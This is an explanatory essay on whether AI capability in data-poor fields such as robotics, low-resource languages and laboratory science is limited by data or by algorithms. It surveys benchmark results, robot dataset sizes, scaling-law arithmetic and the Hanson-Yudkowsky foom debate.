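# Robotics and other data-scarce domains as tests of whether knowledge bottlenecks capability

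## Why data-poor fields matter to the dispute over knowledge and algorithms

Modern AI systems learn from examples, and some fields have far more of them than others. The internet holds enormous amounts of English prose, computer code and photographs, but very few recordings of robots handling objects, little text in most of the world's languages, and only scattered measurements from many kinds of laboratory experiment. AI systems are also weaker in these data-poor fields than in English text, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is a knowledge bottleneck, meaning that capability in a field depends mainly on what a system has learned from data, so more data with the same algorithm would raise it. The rival explanation is an algorithm bottleneck, meaning that capability depends mainly on how well a system learns and reasons, so a better method with the same data would raise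 it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long argued over a broader version of this question.

### Three lags

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University, records both ends of the contrast. By its account the best models have reached or come close to the human level on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in household chores, the best robot controller finished 12.4% of its tasks. (The survey's highlights call these "real household tasks", but the contest takes place in a simulator.)

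The 12.4% is already out of date. In the 2026 contest, the second-placed system finished 41.2% of its attempts on a private test of 100 chores, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, since the 2025 contest had 50 chores and a looser time limit. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), by the team that won in 2025, allows a closer comparison. On the 50 chores common to both years, their learned controller's score for partial completion rose from 0.260 to 0.371. That team came ninth in 2026, so the leaders probably gained more.

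The situation in physical homes is similar. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News) reports that the robot company Figure tested its humanoid in 30 homes it had never entered, where it had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure announced in September 2026 that the robot had completed 56% of the trials. These are company figures, and *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* (Gulf News) notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. Other chores are further off. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of the public evidence conducted in February for the research group Epoch AI, found no robot that could clean a kitchen from start to finish, and none that had attempted a complete pasta dish or salad.

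General models can nonetheless handle objects. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) had a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, command a physical robot arm directly. Without demonstrations, it completed 104 of 108 tabletop trials, but a successful trial took 280 seconds on average, of which the model spent 211 reasoning. General models still do much worse on a wider mix of handling tasks. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten of them 182 such tasks in October, and the best completed 47.8%. So robotics now lags mostly in long chores, varied settings and speed.

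Round-trip translation shows the lag in language clearly. A model translates a text through a sequence of languages and back to the original, and a judge scores the result. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (April 2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 93.0 on sequences of languages with plenty of digital text. On low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on, it averaged 79.4, and the next-best model averaged 64.4. The size of the gap depends on the task. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which covers older models, finds English ahead of the African average throughout. Yet one of those models sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, while translating into African languages was much harder.

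In laboratory science, models lag human experts mainly in judging which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on predicting the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from papers published after March 2025, too late for the models to have trained on the results. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they thought unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. A chemist deciding which experiments to skip needs to judge which predictions to trust. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer releases have since overtaken, so current scores may differ.

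### What hangs on the answer

The two explanations call for different ways of monitoring for dangerous capabilities. If one general ability carries over to every field, a company could improve a model on text and code, and the new version would also be competent at physical or scientific work, without anyone having bought a fleet of robots or commissioned thousands of measurements. An observer watching for a build-up of data would see nothing, and the first sign would be a test result or an accident.

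If knowledge limits capability, somebody has to gather examples in each field, and progress should come one field at a time. Gathering examples takes equipment, wages and floor space. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes data-collection factories where people's only job is to steer robots through tasks. Governments and rival companies can notice such factories. They would also have longer to prepare, because a system that had learned to fold towels would still need new examples before it could run a chemistry bench.

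The Apple trials look like a small case of ability carrying over, since Apple's researchers supplied no robot data, though the model's training may already have included some. Stanford HAI notes that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, and outsiders cannot check what went into them. A knowledge bottleneck does not ensure that progress is visible either. Figure credits much of its result to a proprietary dataset of human behaviour, and the dataset's effect on the robots became public only when the company chose to announce it. Data-driven progress may therefore be easier to see, but it is not always visible.

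A lack of knowledge may limit capability in some fields but not in others. Better reasoning might be enough to improve how robots handle objects on a tabletop, while better translation into Wolof might require more Wolof text. An AI developer or regulator would then need to know which fields depend on more data.

### From a recording to a movement

Pretraining is the first, broad stage of a model's training, usually on web text and images. Potter explains that with text, the developer gives the model part of a passage and has it predict what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the difference. Any existing passage can be used, and one passage yields many exercises. Later training uses a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples to fit the model to a particular use.

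Robots need a different kind of example, called a demonstration, which is a recording of a task being done. The most common way to make one is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely through the task. The recording stores the camera images and the state of the robot at each moment. Training a program to copy such recordings is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the program predicts what the expert did next. Because the robot itself performs the task during teleoperation, the recorded movements are ones it can make. But every hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, which makes delicate work clumsy. Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful.

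The robot policy is the program that learns from them and turns what a robot senses into its next movements. The robot in the BEHAVIOR contest has a rolling base, a jointed torso, and two arms, each with seven joints and a gripper. It has one camera in its head and one on each wrist. He and colleagues' policy takes in the three camera views and readings of the robot's position and joints. It outputs 23 numbers for each time step: three for the base, four for the torso, fourteen for the arms and two for the grippers. It plans 32 steps at a time, about two seconds of movement.

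Larchenko and colleagues had 200 demonstrations of making microwave popcorn, one of the chores they trained their policy to do. When the operator is moving the simulated robot's arm towards the popcorn bag, for example, the input is the three camera images, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, along with the robot's joint readings and a code that stands for the chore. From this input, the policy learns to predict the operator's next 30 commands. Each command is 21 numbers in the team's more compact format, including seven for each arm.

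The larger part of the network turns each image into 256 tokens, which are lists of numbers the network can compute with, and combines them with the joint readings and the chore. A smaller part, the action expert, uses the result to produce the movement. It learns to do this by removing noise. During training the program blends the operator's real commands with random numbers, and the action expert has to work out the direction from the commands to the noise. Write *a* for the 30 recorded commands, *ε* for the noise and *t* for the share of noise in the blend. The action expert receives

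*tε* + (1 − *t*)*a*

and should output *ε* − *a*. Training reduces the squared error of that output, over many moments and many blends. When the policy later controls the robot, it starts from pure noise and works backwards to a set of 30 commands, which includes the path of the arm towards the bag. The robot carries out some of them, the cameras supply new images, and the policy plans the next stretch.

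The larger part of this network is its backbone, a vision-language model called PaliGemma that was pretrained on images and text. A model that starts with this kind of pretraining and is then trained on demonstrations to output robot actions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The hope is that the backbone can already distinguish a popcorn bag from a plate, so the model needs the scarce demonstrations only to learn the movements. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model, though the best results still depend on further training for each task.

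A good score from a vision-language-action model (VLA) does not show that it can do new tasks. Larchenko and colleagues' policy uses a learned code for each of the 100 chores instead of written instructions, so it cannot take a written request for a different chore.

Copying also has a weakness that matters more as chores get longer. He and colleagues point out that small control errors accumulate, and that scenes that look alike may call for different actions. For example, an open microwave looks much the same before the robot puts the bag in as after it has taken the bag out. To address this, they give the policy two earlier images and an estimate of how far the chore has progressed.

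### What a success rate measures

A success rate is the share of trials in which the robot finishes the whole task. Many robotics papers also give partial credit, and the two numbers can differ widely. The BEHAVIOR Challenge defines each chore by a list of conditions, such as an object being in the right place or an appliance being switched on. An attempt succeeds if it meets all of them within one and a half times the average human duration. Any other attempt earns the fraction of conditions it met, and the contest ranks entrants by their average score. He and colleagues' system has an average score of 0.615 and a success rate of 41.2%, so mistaking the score for the success rate would overstate how often the robot finishes a task by about half. Huang and colleagues saw the same gap in general models, which would reach an early subgoal and then lose hold of the object or stop before finishing.

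An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. The success rate of *π*₀, a well-known VLA, ranges from 0% to 94% across the tasks in *ManipScope* (2026), each tried 100 times. Even with 100 trials, a measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 54%, and many robotics papers run far fewer. Apple's 104 successes come from nine trials on each of twelve tasks, enough to show that the arm usually succeeded on them but too few to rank the tasks.

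The rate also measures the performance of the whole system. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another entry on the 2026 chores, one trained model finished 27.2% of the public test episodes, according to its developers' records. Several models together finished 40.6%, and the complete system finished 45.4%. The last figure therefore substantially overstates what a single policy had learned.

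What a study can show therefore depends on what it varied and what it held fixed. Comparing robotics with English text varies nearly everything at once: the amount of data, the hardware, the need for speed and the harm a mistake can do. Any of the last three could produce the same lag as missing data. Giving one policy more demonstrations without changing its learning method is a cleaner test. A large gain would favour the knowledge bottleneck, whereas a large gain from a new method on the same demonstrations would favour the algorithm bottleneck. Changes to pretraining are harder to interpret. Figure held its task data constant and found that success fell from 56% to 9% without pretraining on human behaviour, but the pretraining might have supplied either knowledge about homes or a more general skill that helped the model learn more from the task data. Trials of general models with no known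 robot training test whether ability carries over from other fields, provided the training really contained no robot data. Studies that replace robot recordings with simulation or generated data bear on whether a shortage of real recordings has to hold a field back.

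## What each view predicts when data is scarce

From June to December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI system could improve so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. The debate was not about household robots or languages with little text, but the speed of such a takeoff depends on what an AI must acquire to become good at a new task. Their disagreement on that point leads to different expectations for fields where examples are scarce.

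### Content against architecture

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson expects future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to content and computing power, with architecture adding little. He uses "content" to mean the many facts, skills and small insights a system has about particular subjects, and "architecture" to mean its general design for thinking about any subject.

Hanson's main reason is that most of the value of past innovation came from many small improvements, and improvements that help with a wide range of tasks are rare. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so a single insight that improved performance on all of them would be exceptional. In *How Different AGI Software*, he adds that most innovation comes from detailed practice. On this view, a field with few examples has to wait until it accumulates its own content, even if other fields advance.

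Hanson also relies on Douglas Lenat, who built EURISKO, an early self-improving program. Lenat concluded that the main obstacle for such programs was their lack of knowledge, because a system learns faster the more knowledge it has. He then built CYC, an enormous hand-coded store of common knowledge. Hanson conceded that CYC still did not learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content or the wrong kind. The argument is weak here, since any failure could be explained by saying that the system does not have enough content yet.

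Yudkowsky thinks general design matters far more. He attributed the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees largely to humans' better brain design. Hanson's reply, which fits the same history, was that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate insights and pass them on.

Yudkowsky and Hanson later argued about AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. It learned the board game Go without studying any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side because the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that it was one more simple general tool, like sorting or linear regression, and that most real problems need complex combinations of such tools.

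AlphaGo Zero's result is weaker evidence about scarce data than it looks. It showed that a program could learn Go without human knowledge of the game, but not that a program could learn without experience of it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, and the rules of Go determined the winner of each one exactly. Nobody has comparable rules for a robotics task such as pulling on a wet towel, where the exact outcome can't be calculated.

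Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and listed three conditions that Hanson's position would need in an open one. The world would have to contain many "empirical bits", facts that a learner can get only from observation. Those facts would have to be hard to learn even for an AI that thinks very fast. And AIs would have to be unable to quickly absorb what humans have already learned. He doubted that all three conditions held. The first is plausible in robotics, since thinking alone can't reveal how slippery a particular plate is. The third is much less certain, and it is the one that trials of general models on robots can test.

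### Evidence that nobody has used yet

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) accepts that thought cannot replace observation in every field, and distinguishes fields by what limits their progress. High-energy physics is limited by particle accelerators and parts of astronomy by space telescopes, so doubling the speed at which those astronomers think would help little. Theoretical mathematics is limited only by thought. Yudkowsky offers a rough test. If a laboratory shuts overnight so its researchers can sleep, its work must depend more on their thinking than on its instruments. Most laboratories do shut, so he infers that instruments do not limit most research. But a laboratory may also close to save on wages or because nobody is there to load the samples.

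He also raises an objection to his own view, which is that physical equipment could slow an AI down even after reasoning stops being the limit. If thinking becomes abundant, investment should go into better sensors and manipulators, but these take much longer to build than a new algorithm takes to write. He replies that the world already holds vast amounts of recorded data, and that humans are very inefficient at drawing conclusions from the evidence they have.

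In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky explored how much a better learner could infer from the same evidence. He imagined a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam and wrote that by the third frame it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis. Doubts about this passage prompted a separate essay, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider the theory, which is much easier than having grounds to prefer it. For an apple near the ground, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by less than one part in a hundred million, which no webcam can detect. A perfect learner could list both theories after three frames but couldn't choose between them from the video.

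Even the strongest algorithm needs data that distinguishes the possibilities. The word for a plant, for example, is mostly an arbitrary convention, so a model whose data doesn't include the Wolof word can't derive it by reasoning and can at best guess it from related languages. Grammar is more regular, and a good learner might recover much of it from a few pages of text.

### Skills that arrive together

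Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further on how skills spread. In *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), he guesses that some AI will at some point start to generalise far outside its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and probably without being explicitly trained for its most skilled feats. He reasons that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as the same few laws of arithmetic apply to whatever a person is counting. A system that learns to think well in one field is therefore learning something it can use in others.

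Soares notes that humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. The example shows that evolution did not have to supply the skill in advance, but not that the engineers needed little data, since they tested a great many engines and rockets, some of which exploded. Soares is also describing a future threshold, so a robot that fails in a kitchen today is no evidence against him, and a smooth rise in robot skill would be only weak evidence.

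The writer Gwern Branwen (2020) gives a different account of broad ability in *The scaling hypothesis*, arguing that neural networks become more general as they absorb more data and computing power, and that new abilities appear along the way. He was responding to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. Many people had expected the increase in size to bring diminishing returns, and Branwen says the results surprised him too. He also emphasises meta-learning, in which a network with enough varied training gets better at learning new tasks from a few examples. In a follow-up two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis had held up.

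The success of scaling only partly fits either original debater's view. The method was simple and general, as Yudkowsky would have hoped, but it needed huge amounts of text and hardware, which fits Hanson's view better. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on their predictions, took Hanson's model to imply that each skill would need custom engineering, so deep learning could not work at all. That seems too harsh, since Hanson had already said that mass data beats elegant theories, though his enthusiasm for the hand-coded CYC now looks less justified.

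Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, doubts that scaling today's language models is enough. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. Byrnes cites the human cortex as proof that such a core exists, because it learns everything from carpentry to chemistry, including skills that no ancestor ever needed. If he is right, current models should keep struggling where they have few examples, but a new algorithm could quickly close several of these gaps. On his view, poor results from today's robots are therefore compatible with very rapid progress later.

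### Three claims that are easy to merge

These writers make three different claims, two about knowledge and one about algorithms, though they are often sorted into just two camps, knowledge and algorithms.

The **domain-data claim** is that a system does badly at a task because it has seen too few examples of that task or closely related ones. Hanson's emphasis on specific content fits this claim. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and that intelligence should be no exception.

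The **broad-knowledge claim** is that knowledge limits capability, but much of that knowledge can come from other fields. Branwen's hypothesis is a version of this claim, and so is Lenat's idea that knowledge speeds up learning, so Hanson's own side is divided. If the claim is right, a model trained on enough text about plates, friction and geometry needs fewer recordings of robots handling plates.

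The **algorithm claim** is that capability is limited by how well a system turns experience into skill. Yudkowsky and Byrnes hold versions of it. Soares's prediction fits either of the last two claims, since the general lessons he describes could come from broad training or from a better way of learning.

Success without domain data is evidence against the domain-data claim, but it doesn't favor either of the other two. For example, if Claude Opus 5.5 was trained without robot recordings, its success in Apple's tabletop trials is hard to reconcile with the claim that a robot arm needs robot data, at least for slow work on a table. But the model was also trained on an enormous amount of text and images, using methods that had improved over years, and either could explain its success. Failure without domain data is also hard to interpret, because it is consistent with all three claims.

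Broad knowledge can also produce what looks like a better algorithm. A model that has learned to learn gains more from each new example, but this improvement still counts as knowledge if the training procedure stayed the same.

### A formula for scarce data

A standard formula shows why a lag cannot settle the matter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and summarised the results as

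*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts examples it has not seen. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data, because some things are unpredictable, such as which hand an operator will use to pick up a cup. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from limited model size, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. *A* and *B* set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly each term shrinks as the model or the dataset grows.

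As an invented example, suppose a robot policy learns from 10,000 demonstrations, with *B* = 8 and *b* = 0.25. Since 10,000 to the power 0.25 is 10, the loss from scarce data is 8/10, or 0.8. If *E* is 0.5 and the loss from limited model size is 0.2, the total loss is 1.5.

Halving the 0.8 means raising the divisor from 10 to 20. Collecting more demonstrations can do this, but it takes 160,000 of them, sixteen times as many. A method with a better exponent can do it with the original 10,000, if it raises *b* from 0.25 to about 0.325. Either way the total loss falls from 1.5 to 1.1, so you can't tell from the losses alone which change was made.

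The better exponent is worth sixteen times the data at 10,000 demonstrations but only four times the data at 100, so it helps least where examples are scarcest. A method that halved *B* instead would be worth sixteen times the data at any dataset size. Some evidence suggests that improvements usually take this second form. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that better models lowered the error on translation, language, image and speech tasks without appearing to change the exponent.

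Real exponents are uncertain too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.28 for their text, which means that halving the data term would take about twelve times as much text. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original paper's plots and got 0.37, which lowers that to just under seven times. Both estimates are for the same algorithm. The formula also describes prediction error on examples like those in training, not a robot's success rate, which may barely change as the error falls or may jump after a small improvement.

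### Counting knowledge from elsewhere

The formula has no separate term for what a model learned in other fields. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) added one that measures the benefit of pretraining in units of domain data. They trained some models only on Python code, and others on English text first and then on the same Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much Python a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch. The effective data from pretraining is that amount minus the Python the pretrained model actually saw.

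For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text had the same effect as adding roughly a thousand times that much Python. This benefit, measured as effective data, grew with the amount of Python to the power 0.18, so ten times the Python brought only about one and a half times the benefit. Pretraining therefore helped most, relative to the amount of domain data, where that data was scarcest. Larger models gained more from it. Where Python was plentiful, pretraining could even hurt small models, apparently by making them slower to adapt.

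In the invented example, pretraining worth 150,000 demonstrations would bring the policy's total to 160,000 and its loss to 1.1. This is a third way to reach the same result, and it needs neither new demonstrations nor a new method. However, text and Python are closely related, since programmers write comments and name things in English. How much of a towel-folding robot's training can come from text and photographs is a separate question, but researchers can apply the same calculation to it.

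Data is therefore scarce only relative to a learner's sample efficiency, meaning how much performance it gains from a given number of examples. In the example, 10,000 demonstrations leave a data loss of 0.8 when the exponent is 0.25. With an exponent of 0.5 they would leave 0.08, and nobody would call the field data-poor. Hanson can attribute a robot's clumsiness to missing content, while Yudkowsky can attribute it to inefficient use of the data it has. The lag fits both accounts equally well, and would still do so if it were twice as large.

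### Interventions that separate the claims

The three claims predict different results when researchers change one ingredient at a time. The table shows the result each claim would predict if it were the whole truth in a given field.

| Intervention | If domain data is the limit | If broad knowledge is the limit | If the algorithm is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add domain data, same method | Large gain, mostly on the tasks in the new data | Some gain, smaller for models with broader pretraining | Small gain for each added example |
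| Add pretraining from other fields | Little gain | Large gain, especially with few domain examples | Little gain once pretraining is already broad |
| Change the method, same data | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain, probably in several fields |
| Supply data from simulation | Large gain if the simulation is accurate, little if not | Some gain even from a rough or loosely related simulation | Gain only with enormous numbers of simulated examples |
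| Put the knowledge in the prompt | Gain where words can carry what is missing, little for physical skill | Large gain, because the model can already use what it reads | Little gain, because the model makes poor use of it |

Judging whether an improvement is "large" requires a common unit for data and methods. Otherwise, a researcher could favour either side by comparing a huge new dataset with a minor change of method. One such unit is effective data, the amount of data the old method would need to match the new one. If a new method with 10,000 demonstrations performs as well as the old method with 160,000, the change is equivalent to having sixteen times as much data, and a laboratory can weigh it against the price of collecting the other 150,000 demonstrations.

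Some rows are easier to interpret than others. A new method may include its designers' knowledge, such as the geometry of the robot's arm, and part of the gain then comes from that knowledge. Simulation also contains people's knowledge, since somebody had to know the physics to program it. A prompt adds facts without changing the model's parameters, but if the model still fails, it may be unable to use what it read, or the prompt may have left out something difficult to put into words, such as how firmly to grip an egg.

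Comparing methods at a single amount of data can mislead. A researcher who tests a new method only at 100 demonstrations may dismiss it even though its scaling exponent would have made it better at 10,000, and one who tests pretraining only where demonstrations are plentiful may miss most of its benefit. The most useful experiments train models with and without the change at several amounts of data and compare how performance improves.

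## How much less data these fields have

The best-known estimate of how far robotics trails language in data is a "100,000-year data gap". In a 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the training data for a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of came to about one year.

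### Where the 100,000 years come from

The editorial gives the result without the arithmetic. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg described the result as the time needed to read the text alone, whereas the editorial also counts images.

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is about right for reading the text used to train one of today's biggest models, which Potter puts at tens of trillions of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute, or 23,400 tokens an hour. At that speed, someone who read day and night would get through about 205 million tokens a year and about 20 trillion in 100,000 years. The 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 would take about 1,500 years.

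Goldberg's figure for robot data, one year of data collected per calendar year, is also about right. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, reports that the company Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year to train *π*₀, which is 1.1 years of continuous recording. Goldberg concluded that at current rates, a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's, or 100,000 years of data, would take 100,000 years to collect.

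This last step assumes that collection never speeds up, but it did within three months. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings, with more than 10,000 hours added every week. That rate adds 59 years of data per calendar year and would cut the wait to about 1,700 years.

The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg told The Robot Report that robots would need much more because they are more complex to train, but he gave no estimate. The assumption is a numerical version of the claim that knowledge bottlenecks capability, and the calculation provides no evidence for it.

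### Robot datasets in 2026

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks is ABC-130K, which has 3,500 hours of recordings. Private collections are far bigger, but most of them record people. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi used over 100,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers in homes, shops, factories and offices, but recorded only about 7,200 hours on its own robots. In April 2026 Generalist claimed over half a million hours of data for its GEN-1 model. People wearing low-cost devices recorded this data, and the company says the model's pretraining used no robot data.

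Several other collections can be compared with these. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) breaks down the data NVIDIA used to train its GR00T 2 model. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) reports the output of a Beijing training base with more than 150 robots. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) assembled video of people doing physical activities. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has 200,000 hours of data from its parcel-sorting machines, according to a talk abstract from LIDS, a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The table converts the hours into years of continuous recording.

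| Dataset | Who or what is moving | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | Robots | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| Xiaomi, own robots | Robots | 7,200 | 0.8 |
| NVIDIA, teleoperation | Robots | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Beijing training base | Robots | nearly 30,000 | 3.4 |
| Ambi Robotics | Robots sorting parcels | 200,000 | 23 |
| Xiaomi, pretraining | People with handheld grippers | over 100,000 | 11 |
| NVIDIA, human video | People wearing head cameras | 402,730 | 46 |
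| Generalist, GEN-1 | People wearing recording devices | over 500,000 | 57 |
| HumanNet | People on video | 1,000,000 | 114 |

Most of these figures are the developers' own counts. Generalist's is at least consistent with its earlier announcement, since 270,000 hours growing by 10,000 a week would have reached nearly half a million by April. According to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026), NVIDIA also holds a million hours of human recordings and released a tenth of them in November.

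How fast robotics is catching up therefore depends on what counts as domain data. Excluding parcel sorting, the largest collections of robot recordings here have grown from about one year of data to about three since Goldberg wrote. The growth is more than fiftyfold if recordings of people's movements also count. Human video shows what a hand did to an object, but not the commands a particular robot would need to do the same.

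### Hours are a poor unit

An hour of robot video and an hour of reading hold very different amounts of information, and nobody knows how to convert between them. At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 images an hour. At 256 tokens an image, as in Larchenko and colleagues' policy, that makes 9.2 million tokens, almost 400 times what a person reads in an hour. But a camera pointed at a table records nearly the same picture ten times a second. The post on It Can Think therefore counts each image as one useful token, which reduces the ratio to about one and a half.

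The size of the gap depends on that choice. Llama 2, an older language model from Meta, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. With one useful token per image, a robot would have to record for about 6,300 years to match it. With 256, it would take about 25 years, and Generalist would already have more than twice the data it needed. The blog post raises the longer estimate to roughly 70,000 years with a tenfold allowance for downtime, then cuts it to 0.7 years by assuming a fleet of 1,000 robots and large amounts of simulation and human video. The post calls this "made-up math", and Goldberg's figure is no more reliable.

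Recordings also repeat one another. Ambi's machines have handled over 100 million packages, and the hundred-millionth probably added little information about handling parcels and none about handling other objects, such as pasta. Xiaomi's researchers say teleoperated data is highly redundant because it covers few tasks and places. Generalist concluded from its own experiments that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence is thin. It compared eight pretraining datasets without giving their sizes, and the resulting prediction errors differed by less than 5% on each group of tasks.

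### Languages and laboratory science

Languages are easier to compare because a web page is roughly the same kind of thing in all of them. In 2023 counts, English was the main language of about 46% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for training language models. Greek was the main language of about 0.6% and Swahili of less than 0.01%, so English had nearly 80 times as many pages as Greek and several thousand times as many as Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers.

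Performance falls much less steeply than the amount of text. In the round-trip translation test, the best model scored only about 15% lower on low-resource languages than on those with plenty of text. A judge's score is not proportional to skill, so this drop can't be compared directly with the drop in text, but performance clearly does not fall a thousandfold when the amount of text does. This may be because a model can apply much of what it learned in English to Swahili.

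In biology, models can even do worse on the problem with more records. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined protein structures, holds more than 200,000 entries. Tahoe-100M, a dataset released in 2025, records how 100 million cancer cells respond to drugs. It has about 500 times as many records, yet models predict protein structures far better than they predict cell responses.

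The paradox mostly disappears when one counts experiments instead of cells. Tahoe-100M covers about 1,100 drug treatments in 50 lines of cancer cells, or about 55,000 combinations, and thousands of cells that received the same treatment are close to repeats. That leaves about a quarter as many distinct examples as the Protein Data Bank has structures, and none from healthy tissue. But this unit was chosen after the result was known, and almost any field can be made to look data-poor if one is free enough to choose the unit.

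### Robots that collect data at work

Goldberg doubts that deliberate collection can close the data gap in robotics. Eight hours of teleoperation yield only eight hours of data. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but he considers it unreliable for handling objects. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from it. He would rather collect data from robots doing paid work, but the general-purpose robots whose data would help most do not exist yet.

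He therefore proposes to start by making a robot that does one narrow job well enough to sell, using what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers would build separate modules from geometry and physics, such as one that calculates which joint angles will put a gripper in a given place, and combine them with learned components. The robot would record data as it worked, and this data would improve it and help it learn related jobs, which would bring in more varied data. He argues that Waymo's robotaxis and Ambi's machines already work this way. Ambi's machines have gone from sorting packages to stacking them, though they still drop a package a few times an hour and people step in to help.

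The proposal addresses the problem that robots must be useful before they can collect data at work, but need data to become useful. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Engineering could supply the first useful robot, but it is less clear that the process would spread from handling parcels to working in kitchens. Ambi collected its 200,000 hours over about four years, roughly a tenth of the rate that Generalist claims, and Goldberg's own talk abstract describes closing the gap only for "a practical subclass of robot skills".

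Goldberg expects learning from data to win eventually, so he is not arguing for the algorithm side. His modules also contain knowledge that their engineers built in.

### The debate among roboticists

In May 2025 Goldberg moderated a debate at a robotics conference in Atlanta on whether data will "solve" robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the debate and appeared in the same issue as his editorial. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the speeches.

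Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data. Rus said that physical models work in controlled settings but break down outside them, and that no model built from first principles can capture a job like folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, their robots began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program by hand.

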